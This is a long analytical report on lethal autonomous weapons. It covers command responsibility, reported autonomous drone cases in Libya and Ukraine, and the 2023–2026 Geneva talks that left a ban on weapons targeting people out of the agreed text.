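Russia also relies on command responsibility, the principle that superiors answer for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or had reason to know of them and did not act. This does not solve the problem either. Software cannot commit a crime, so there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for.

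Opponents of a ban can reply that this also happens with ordinary weapons. If a guided bomb malfunctions and hits a school, usually nobody goes to prison, and few people conclude that guided bombs should be illegal. IHL has always tolerated honest and reasonable mistakes. The comparison is fair for occasional malfunctions, but less so for a weapon that regularly kills protected people while working as designed, as the classifier in the example would.

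The ICRC's reading of the law narrows the accountability gap by holding users responsible for activating the weapon. Under this reading, users must allow for every reasonably foreseeable change before the weapon strikes. If they cannot sufficiently understand and predict its effects, the ICRC compares the attack to "blind firing" and considers it unlawful, so a commander could not defend himself by saying he did not know what the weapon would do. According to the Lieber Institute's report on the Geneva talks of March 2026, the United States has proposed a standard that sounds more lenient, "good faith human judgement and care". A commander who had trusted the software honestly but unwisely might find this standard easier to meet.

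A ban would simplify individual responsibility if states made breaches a crime, as the mine treaty requires its parties to do. A prosecutor would have to prove that the commander knowingly used an autonomous weapon set to target people, but no longer what he expected it to do to each person. The evidence could still be hard to get, because investigators would need the weapon's software or records to show that no pilot had chosen the victim.

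## 2020 to 2026: what is known of autonomous weapons used against people in war

Investigators in Libya and Ukraine have had to work out from wreckage and second-hand accounts whether a pilot or a program had chosen the target. By early December 2026, nobody had independently confirmed that any autonomous weapon other than a mine had selected and killed a person. The two closest cases are from the war in Ukraine. A Ukrainian manufacturer says his drones did this in 2024, but the claim rests on his word. In July 2026, a Russian drone that apparently chose its own target killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, but its software was searching for gas tanks.

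### Libya, 2020

In spring 2020, forces of the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back the troops of General Khalifa Haftar. The 548-page report of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was monitoring an arms embargo, is famous for a few lines about this retreat. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. According to the panel, these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

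Journalists noticed the passage at the end of May 2021. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said that the incident, if confirmed, was probably the first known case of a machine-learning weapon being used to kill, but that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* was less cautious, announcing that the UN had "revealed" the use of autonomous weapons.

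The panel's wording supports less than that. Its use of "or" doesn't make clear which weapons attacked which targets. The sentence about connectivity describes what the munitions could do, so any drone that attacked may still have had a link. The panel didn't write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Some coverage quoted the phrase "significant casualties" as if it described Haftar's soldiers, but in the report it refers to his Pantsir air-defence systems.

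The evidence was also thin. *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, published on the French military site Theatrum Belli, points out that the war and the pandemic forced the panel to work mostly remotely, from witness accounts and social media material. Without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, it is hard to see how anyone could have established that no one was operating them.

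The manufacturer, STM, advertised that the Kargu-2's software could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc.", according to a Verge article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study on an ICRC teaching site. After the UN report, however, STM denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate in its advertising and a political reason to play the matter down after the report.

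Experts disagreed too. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" autonomous attacks. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could operate that way, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also said that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it even harder to attribute casualties to one weapon. McDonald's reading is the safer one. The ICRC evidently did not think the case had changed how armies generally used autonomous weapons, since it told the Geneva expert group in August 2021 that they were still using them mostly against objects.

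### Sentry guns

Some guns that guard borders and bases are built to detect people. The best known are South Korea's, on the border with the North, and Israel's, around Gaza. In 2021 the ICRC understood that an operator had to authorise each use of force by these guns. This is hard to check from outside, because a gun that needs an operator's authorisation may look exactly like one that can fire without it.

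### Ukraine: guidance after a person has chosen

In Ukraine, a person still chooses the target of most drone attacks. A pilot steers the drone by radio or fibre-optic cable, or someone enters coordinates before launch. In 2025, Russia fired hundreds of long-range drones a night at Ukrainian cities, many of the Iranian Shahed design. According to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), these drones usually fly to a preset target with almost no autonomy, although some variants carry computers that can recognise targets and switch between them.

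AI has mostly been used to steer drones in the last part of the flight. The pilot selects a target, and software keeps the drone on course for it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until 2026 both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only in this way. NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, an Associated Press report, also describes systems that keep tracking a target despite jamming.

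Press reports often don't distinguish between tracking a target and choosing one. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) describes drones on both sides that sometimes complete "the final lethal seconds of an attack on their own". Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon if a pilot has already chosen the target.

Software can recognize a target without choosing what to attack. An engineer at the Ukrainian company TFL told WhoWhatWhy, a US news site, that the company's software could tell a truck from a tank or a decoy. This is the maker's own claim, and it concerns vehicles rather than people. Some of the drones that Ukraine uses against Shahed drones fly to the point where they will meet the target and lock on by themselves, but a person selects the target, orders the strike and can cancel it.

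Several sources conclude that full autonomy has not arrived. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it an aspiration and says human oversight remains critical in decisions to strike. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws the same conclusion from more than a dozen interviews, but it counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if it navigates, detects, selects and strikes without a pilot, "all in one package". The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon is wider. It includes a drone that a pilot flies to the front and that then looks for a target on its own, which the Euromaidan Press definition excludes.

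This partly explains why some experts say such weapons do not exist while others say they are already in use. McAuliffe (2026), a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, takes a middle position in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*. She writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years.

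### The test that a manufacturer describes

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist magazine that his drones had killed Russian soldiers without any human direction. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard software, and attacked. Kokhanovskyy called this "Terminator mode". AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that "everything it sees will be killed", and that his company has not repeated the trial.

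If he is right, these were anti-personnel autonomous weapons of the kind the ICRC wants to ban. Their use may well have broken existing law too, since a weapon that kills everyone it detects will also kill civilians and wounded soldiers.

*Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that the drones sent back no video and that the deaths were inferred from images other drones recorded afterwards. Such images can show bodies, but in a heavily contested town they can't easily show which weapon killed the soldiers, let alone whether software had selected them as targets.

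The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and it has a reason not to, since its rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Small Wars Journal reported that Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step. He therefore has a commercial interest in the claim, but he has also described conduct that his own government prohibits, which a manufacturer would not do lightly. His account is plausible but unproven, though headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* presented it as fact.

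### Russian drones that search for targets

Similar claims about Russia come mainly from Ukraine. *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, published by the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U near Pokrovsk in October 2025. The V2U is a Russian strike drone said to find and select its own targets. The article also says that Russia unveiled another such drone, the Geran-4, in 2026.

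OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, claims that the V2U has attacked groups of people, including at markets. The entry is a machine-written summary of press coverage, and it does not explain how anyone knew that the software had chosen people. A drone that hits a market may have been following coordinates or targeting a van. An attack in which the software chose people would be the clearest case yet for the ICRC's ban, but no forensic evidence of one has been published.

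The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the city, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer 2026, The New York Times) reported the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team. According to them, Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station, where its software was to find a type of target it had been trained to recognise, most likely propane tanks.

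The investigators had several reasons to think that no pilot was involved:

- The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- About six were flying together, and none was transmitting radio signals.
- Each contained a cheap commercial minicomputer made by Nvidia, the American chip company.
- The computer was not encrypted, so the experts could examine its stored images of the terrain and the code that, they said, showed which targets the drone would attack.

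The missing antennas and the radio silence make a live pilot very unlikely, but they don't prove that the drone chose a target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The computer doesn't prove it either, since it also helped the drone navigate by landmarks. The main evidence for autonomy is the code, which is known only from the Ukrainian side. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, though not of the one that killed the three civilians, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products.

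The operators seem to have chosen the station and left the drone's software to select the tank. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool" trained to track specific objects, which makes it sound less independent than the headlines did. It would still count as autonomous under the expert group's approach if the operators had specified only a type of object.

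Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The drone was not targeting people, so the ICRC's proposed ban would not have covered it. The ICRC's proposed limits on other autonomous weapons would have, because they restrict such weapons to military objectives by nature and to places without civilians, and a petrol station in a city is neither.

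Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, against pumps and tanks at petrol stations and against military recruitment centres. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told The New York Times that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those attacks, and the types of target the software selects are not public.

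Kramer notes that software of this kind can learn to recognise a person as readily as a military truck. Staples (2026), a Canadian peace campaigner, warns in the newsletter article *The AI drone that killed on its own* that nothing prevents the next drone from being trained on people. There is no technical barrier, at least if the drone only has to detect a human figure, but distinguishing a soldier from a civilian is harder.

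### Sudan, Lebanon and Iran

In November 2026, Deen (2026) wrote in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* about autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. For Sudan, he cites reports received by the UN that drones killed at least 19 people in one weekend, 10 of them children, and a Sudanese official's statement that a single attack killed more than 150. These figures cover drones in general, and Deen gives no evidence that software chose the victims. Drones flown by a pilot or sent to set coordinates can kill just as many people. He names no autonomous attack in Lebanon.

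In the war with Iran, American forces used AI to help find and prioritise targets. According to Small Wars Journal, a human makes the final decision to attack under current American practice. This describes policy and does not independently verify each strike, but no public evidence contradicts it.

The main cases compare as follows:

| System or event | Who chose the target | What it was meant to hit | Basis for the claim |
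|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Convoys and retreating soldiers | UN panel, working mostly from a distance; the maker denies autonomous use |
| Sentry guns | Sensors detect, a soldier authorises | People | What the ICRC knew in 2021 |
| Drones with final-stage guidance, Ukraine | The pilot | People and vehicles | Many press and expert accounts |
| Test near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Software, allegedly | Anyone in the area | The manufacturer |
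| V2U, 2025 | Software, allegedly | Unclear | Ukrainian and press accounts |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Operators chose the station, software the object | Probably propane tanks | Wreckage and code examined by Ukraine, partly seen by journalists |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, 2026 | Software | Not public | The former defence minister |

The lack of a confirmed case doesn't show that none has happened. Armies have little reason to announce one, and a drone without a data link leaves no operator's log or video. Kallenborn said of Libya that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

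### Software that recommends people as targets

The best-known use of AI against people is in Gaza, and it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts.

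Even if the officers' account is accurate, a person approved each target. The campaigners also distinguish such software from autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites Ukraine as an example of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and Gaza and Iran as examples of harm to civilians that reports have linked to "military AI more broadly".

Critics say the difference between AI that assists a decision and AI that makes it is shrinking in practice. Jaura (2026), in *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control*, writes that a program may rank suspects, select which ones deserve attention and calculate how long there is to act, all before a hurried operator approves the result. Jaura wants a treaty on autonomous weapons to cover this software too. Small Wars Journal goes further and says the difference between "AI-assisted" and "AI-decided" is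 collapsing.

The critics are right about hurried approval, and recommendation software may already have contributed to far more deaths than autonomous weapons have. But the two still differ in some ways, even when an officer barely checks the recommendation. Lavender reportedly marked particular individuals, while an autonomous weapon with a general target profile does not. An officer asked to approve a name can also refuse, and if he approves it, he can later be asked why.

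### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

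Courts have so far reached different results on two designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

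The case concerns who may restrict the use of Claude, and the rulings do not establish that it has selected anyone for attack. A government can reasonably object to a contractor deciding how its forces fight. Anthropic's terms would also bind only its customers, so an army that wanted an autonomous weapon could buy software from another company.

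## October 2023 to September 2026: how the ban was left out of the Geneva text

On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly asked governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross". In September 2026, the expert group in Geneva agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument, which did not include a ban on weapons that target people. The United States and Russia had much removed from the text in the final hours, but the ban had never been in the drafts.

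### Three votes in New York

The joint appeal had no legal force. The General Assembly took up the subject that autumn and in each of the next two years. Member states vote on its weapons resolutions twice, first in a committee where they all have seats and then in the full Assembly.

In 2023 the committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India were among the four against. In 2024 the committee voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, and the Assembly 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

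In 2025 the committee vote in favour fell to 156, with 5 against and 8 abstentions, according to Jones of Stop Killer Robots. The United States, which had voted for the first two resolutions, joined Russia in opposing the third. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes how the two countries took the same position on military AI more broadly. The full Assembly adopted the third resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), on 1 December. It affirms that both IHL and human rights law apply to these weapons.

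None of the three resolutions called for a ban on targeting people. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second led to consultations in New York in May 2025. The large majorities therefore show support for more work on autonomous weapons, but give little evidence of whether governments support the ICRC's proposal.

Some governments did not want that work to leave Geneva. At the New York consultations, Britain helped lead a joint statement that called the CCW the world's "best opportunity" for progress. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* argues that the statement's real purpose was to stop governments from discussing the subject anywhere else. Article 36 campaigns for a treaty and is not neutral about British policy, but supporting the CCW also meant supporting its consensus rule.

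### A mandate that stopped short of a treaty

In November 2023, weeks after the joint appeal, the parties to the CCW gave the expert group a new mandate, quoted in a transcript of the group's last session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines.

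The mandate ran until the end of 2026, the date by which Guterres and Spoljaric wanted a finished treaty. Article 36 pointed out in 2025 that negotiations in the CCW would probably not start before 2027. When the parties set the timetable, they in effect ruled out meeting the deadline.

The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, he says he combined governments' proposals from the first session of 2024 into a rolling text, presented it at the second session, and revised it as the talks went on. Delegations then argued about wording and spent less time restating their general positions.

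Every version began with the understanding that no part had reached consensus until the whole text had. This made it easier for governments to accept a compromise provisionally, but it also let any of them reopen a paragraph on the last night.

### The ban in successive drafts

Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) reproduces an early version of the rolling text in full. The draft prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians. It also prohibited autonomous weapons that could not comply with IHL or that operated without appropriate control or human judgement. It directed states to limit the types of target but did not specify which types.

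Article 36 asked for a "categorical prohibition" on targeting people and raised it at three points in the draft. It argued that the paragraph on attacking civilians was not enough because a person's status depends too much on context for a target profile to capture. It said the limit on types of target should start by excluding people. It also said that asking states to check their data for bias was too weak a response when a biased profile could kill someone. Later drafts kept a paragraph on bias, which matters mostly if weapons may target people, so the drafters seem to have assumed that some would.

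In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states, 39 of them parties to the CCW, saying they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. France and Germany were among them, as the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* notes, but Britain was not. Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025) pointed out that the rolling text still lacked a ban on systems that target people. Article 36 thought this was "unlikely to be resolved in the near term".

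The 18 December 2025 version of the CCW GGE on LAWS text came closest to the ban. It listed measures that states should take with autonomous weapons, including one to "restrict their use to military objects". The usual legal term is "military objectives", and the ICRC cites the passage as a limit to military objectives by nature. Taken literally, the measure would have ruled out using autonomous weapons against people, since a soldier is not an object. But it was only a recommendation, and its stated purpose was to reduce harm to civilians, so a government could have read it as allowing attacks on soldiers.

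The limit to military objectives by nature was also gone from the new version that In den Bosch issued on 5 June 2026, after the group's March session. He put this version into the draft report of 7 July. In August the ICRC criticised the "removal" of the limit and the "lack" of any prohibition on targeting people. These words fit the drafts, since earlier versions had included the limit but not the prohibition. It is not clear which governments wanted the limit taken out.

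In its June paper for governments, the ICRC praised the rolling text as a framework "based on" the two-tier approach, then listed weapons that target humans directly among those the approach would prohibit. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the draft already prohibited them.

Other provisions appeared in some versions and not in others. The July 2024 version required the effects of autonomous weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. That requirement was missing in December 2025 and had returned by July 2026. So governments could get a provision into the text, even late in the process, if enough of them insisted.

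### Why governments did not take it up

In den Bosch consulted the convention's observers online on 28 January 2026. Observers include states outside the convention, international organisations and campaign groups, and they have no say in whether the group adopts a text. Some of them asked for an explicit ban on systems that target people, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026), which does not name them. The chair urged delegations to resolve existing disagreements rather than bring new ideas at this stage. This was a sensible way to finish on time, but it favoured whatever was already in the draft.

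In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) still listed the ban among the issues that the Geneva group was not discussing. Because the ban was hardly debated, governments rarely had to say whether they supported it, so there is no reliable way to list supporters and opponents. However, governments' statements on the wider question give some idea of where they would stand.

Panama came close to endorsing the ban at the September preparatory meeting. It wanted a new protocol with specific prohibitions "in line with the joint appeal" that Guterres and Spoljaric had renewed on 25 August. Austria wanted a protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", but did not say whether weapons that target people would be acceptable. The group had also dropped elements that Switzerland considered central. Switzerland regretted this but did not name them.

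Russia repeated at the same meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. India warned against stigmatising new technologies and asked other governments to remember that states face different security conditions. A ban on one class of weapon is meant to stigmatise it, so India's objection would apply to the ICRC's proposal. Türkiye opposed any step towards a binding instrument.

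The American objection was more technical. According to a United Nations transcript, the US delegate said on 3 September 2026 that the text had to describe legal principles accurately and make clear when something was not law. A ban on targeting people would be new law. The drafters could have met this objection by labelling the ban as a proposal, but they could not have overcome the US preference, shared by Russia, for national guidelines over binding international rules.

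According to the same transcript, fifteen delegations gave their first reactions to a revised draft that day. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss of a paragraph on manufacturing, and Armenia missed a passage on transfers, but nobody mentioned weapons that target people, not even the governments that wanted a strong text. This silence is not evidence of opposition, because the chair had just asked speakers not to go over what they would have liked to have.

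The ban was probably left out largely for tactical reasons. The governments that wanted a treaty needed the group to agree on something before its mandate expired, and several of them said that missing elements could be added during negotiations. The coalition may also have been easier to hold together without the ban. Sixteen of the 42 states that were ready to negotiate in September 2025 belong to NATO. A discussion of the ban would have shown how many of them would give up autonomous attacks on enemy soldiers, and it is far from clear that all of them would.

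### The Red Cross proposal of August 2026

In a working paper for the group's final session, the ICRC first asked governments to preserve the text's definition, its ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, its detailed measures on human judgement and control, and its requirements on testing and predictability. The ICRC then proposed two additions.

The first would make it illegal "in all circumstances to develop and use" autonomous weapons that a person triggers, or whose target profile represents a person. It repeats the ICRC's March 2024 description of the weapons but no longer forbids producing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring them. An army that bought and stored such weapons would have broken the earlier version, but might not break the new one.

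The second addition reads, "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature." LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems. This limit would achieve much of what the first proposal would, because the ICRC's examples of such objectives are all objects. But it covers only use, so a company could still develop a weapon that targets people. Some lawyers also count enemy soldiers as military objectives, so if this were the only limit, lawyers could still argue about whether it allowed LAWS to target soldiers.

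Besides its usual argument that autonomous attacks on people carry a serious risk of violations, the ICRC gave two reasons that apply beyond the battlefield. One is that the weapons could be used in policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. A machine that fires at whoever matches a profile would be very unlikely to meet that test. Although the CCW deals with armed conflict, this argument is relevant to its expert group because a ban on developing the weapons for armies would also keep them from passing from armies to the police.

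The other reason is that weapons spread. The ICRC expects armed groups, criminals and terrorists to acquire anti-personnel autonomous weapons or to modify other autonomous weapons to target people. A ban could keep purpose-built weapons off the market, but it would do less about home-made ones, because a treaty would not bind criminals and commercial drones and software are already easy to buy.

The ICRC called these additions "indispensable" to any future treaty, but it also called the draft without them a "strong and sufficient basis" for starting negotiations. These positions are compatible, because a draft can be enough to start negotiations without containing everything the treaty needs. But by taking both, the ICRC signalled to governments that they could leave the ban for later, which they were already inclined to do.

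### The last week

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September, with about 30 hours of formal meetings. On the second day, Bonnie Docherty told delegates that they should adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and that anything less would undo progress. Her statement appears in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

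Human control was the most difficult subject. At the March session the United States refused to accept the term "human control", and many delegations rejected its "good faith" standard as too weak, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. In September Ireland suggested wording to connect control with judgement. According to a UN transcript, another delegation welcomed the effort but wondered how defence officials could put some of the edits into practice.

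In den Bosch, the chair, circulated a revised draft on Thursday 3 September, before the final night. He had removed a paragraph from the December version under which states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with IHL. He explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. The paragraph had a weakness, since it let states keep small numbers of forbidden weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, and some observers had objected to this in January. But it was also the main passage on weapons that nobody had yet used.

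Several governments said they could make no more concessions. Switzerland called the revised draft the minimum and warned that diluting it further would jeopardize the whole package. Brazil said more wholesale deletions would be untenable. Belgium said any further changes should strengthen the text.

The next day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that agreement was in doubt. A majority supported the draft, but two diplomatic sources said the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions.

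That evening, Robert in den Bosch put on record how the group understood the definition, according to a United Nations transcript. A weapon counts as autonomous if it "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging targets by itself, whatever its designers intended. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The capability standard was a gain for those who wanted broad rules, because a drone with an autonomous mode falls under the definition even if its operators normally fly it by hand.

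Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, then said that "must" in the rest of the text referred only to obligations each state already had. In its view, the passages on control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Türkiye could join the consensus because it had put this reading on record.

The chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting overrun but still officially end on its last day, and asked delegates to return at half past seven. They adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, but it is dated 4 September.

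### Who weakened the text

The fullest account of that final day is a Washington Post report of 26 September, which cited three people familiar with the talks and documents the newspaper had seen. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), an Indian news agency's summary of that report, says that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document. UN staff had switched off the cameras, and civil society observers had been asked to leave. The two delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary by the Chinese agency Xinhua.

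By this account the two countries removed three things:

- language requiring the weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- a provision on ethical considerations
- a requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack

The first two deletions are well supported. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also lists them, along with the removal of references to explainability, traceability, design and development. It adds that the final text refers only to IHL, while earlier drafts referred to all international law, which leaves out human rights law. Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

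The third deletion is harder to assess because the December draft did not require a person to review every target before an attack. Such a rule would have banned autonomous weapons altogether, since they are defined by the absence of that step. The draft did include a provision for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. The newspaper's sources may have meant a provision of this kind. Losing it would still matter, but much less than the summaries suggest.

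A further safeguard seems to have been removed in the last hours. The December draft recommended that a weapon not be able to change its own mission parameters significantly, for example through machine learning during use, without human intervention. Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters on the evening of 4 September. A week later, France listed limits on such changes among the elements missing from the report.

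The United States and Russia were probably not alone. Human Rights Watch refers to "certain states, including" those two. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, also blamed their allies, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that she told Reuters three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours". The State Department and the Russian Foreign Ministry did not answer The Washington Post's questions.

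The lawyers who wanted the cuts had some grounds for them. In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not regard terms in the paragraph on predictability as agreed terms of IHL, or as having a shared meaning. No treaty on the law of war requires a weapon to be "explainable". But according to Xinhua's summary, several provisions of the Pentagon's 2023 directive resemble what the diplomats deleted. The American position is consistent only if the United States objects to international rules as such, and not to the content of the safeguards.

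All the governments that had said on Thursday what they would not accept joined the consensus on Friday night. They had little choice, because refusing would have ended three years of talks with no agreed text. This put the countries that cared least about having a text in the best position to bargain. Human Rights Watch, which had warned on Tuesday against anything weaker than the draft, called the weaker text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

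### The adopted text and the ICRC's list

Even without the ban, the report defines lethal autonomous weapons, which the group had failed to do for a decade. It restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL and affirms that control and human judgement are necessary for compliance. It also covers legal reviews, risk reduction and human accountability. Italy noted that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly", which leaves a commander considerable freedom.

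The table compares the ICRC's main demands with the December 2025 draft and the outcome. The last column draws on Human Rights Watch and on what governments told the preparatory meeting.

| What the ICRC wants | Draft of December 2025 | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on weapons that target people | Absent | Absent |
| A ban on unpredictable weapons | No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL; references to predictability and reliability deleted |
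| Military objectives by nature only | "Military objects", as a recommendation | Deleted by June 2026 |
| Limits on duration, area and scale | Recommended | Some measures on control remain; Panama misses practical guidance |
| Human supervision and timely deactivation | Human judgement and control needed; deactivation or self-destruction recommended | Control and human judgement needed, directly or indirectly |
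| Rules on development, production and transfer | States to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Paragraph deleted, as were references to design and development |
| Legal reviews and realistic testing | Recommended, including after modifications | Reviews remain; France misses rules on modified weapons and details of testing |
| A binding treaty | Left open | Left open; the text itself binds nobody |

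France told the preparatory meeting that the report confirmed the two-tier approach. The report does have two tiers, but the upper one contains only weapons and uses that IHL already forbids. The ICRC had proposed its two additions so that the text would "not merely restate" existing law. Campaigners called the failure to address weapons designed to strike people a major omission, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*.

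The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue, but it did not recommend negotiations. By then 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, including a majority of the parties to the CCW (70 of 128). That majority had formed around a text without the ban. If negotiations began in the CCW, supporters of the ban would first have to persuade their own allies, and then the two governments that had just struck out the word "reliable".

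## October and November 2026: the UN vote and the Review Conference

The expert group had left the Review Conference to decide what to do with the elements agreed in September. The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, and about 100 countries wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Early on Saturday 21 November, after a night of bargaining, the conference told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but left open whether the instrument would be binding. The parties argued about whether to negotiate and what to call the result. None of the reported drafts mentioned weapons that target people.

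### The vote in New York

On 29 October, 163 countries in a General Assembly committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the same total. The resolution received seven more votes than the 2025 resolution and one fewer than the first, in 2023.

The 2025 resolution asked the parties to the CCW to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", as Jones reported at the time. The group completed them in September 2026, so governments that had voted for the resolution could reasonably expect negotiations to follow.

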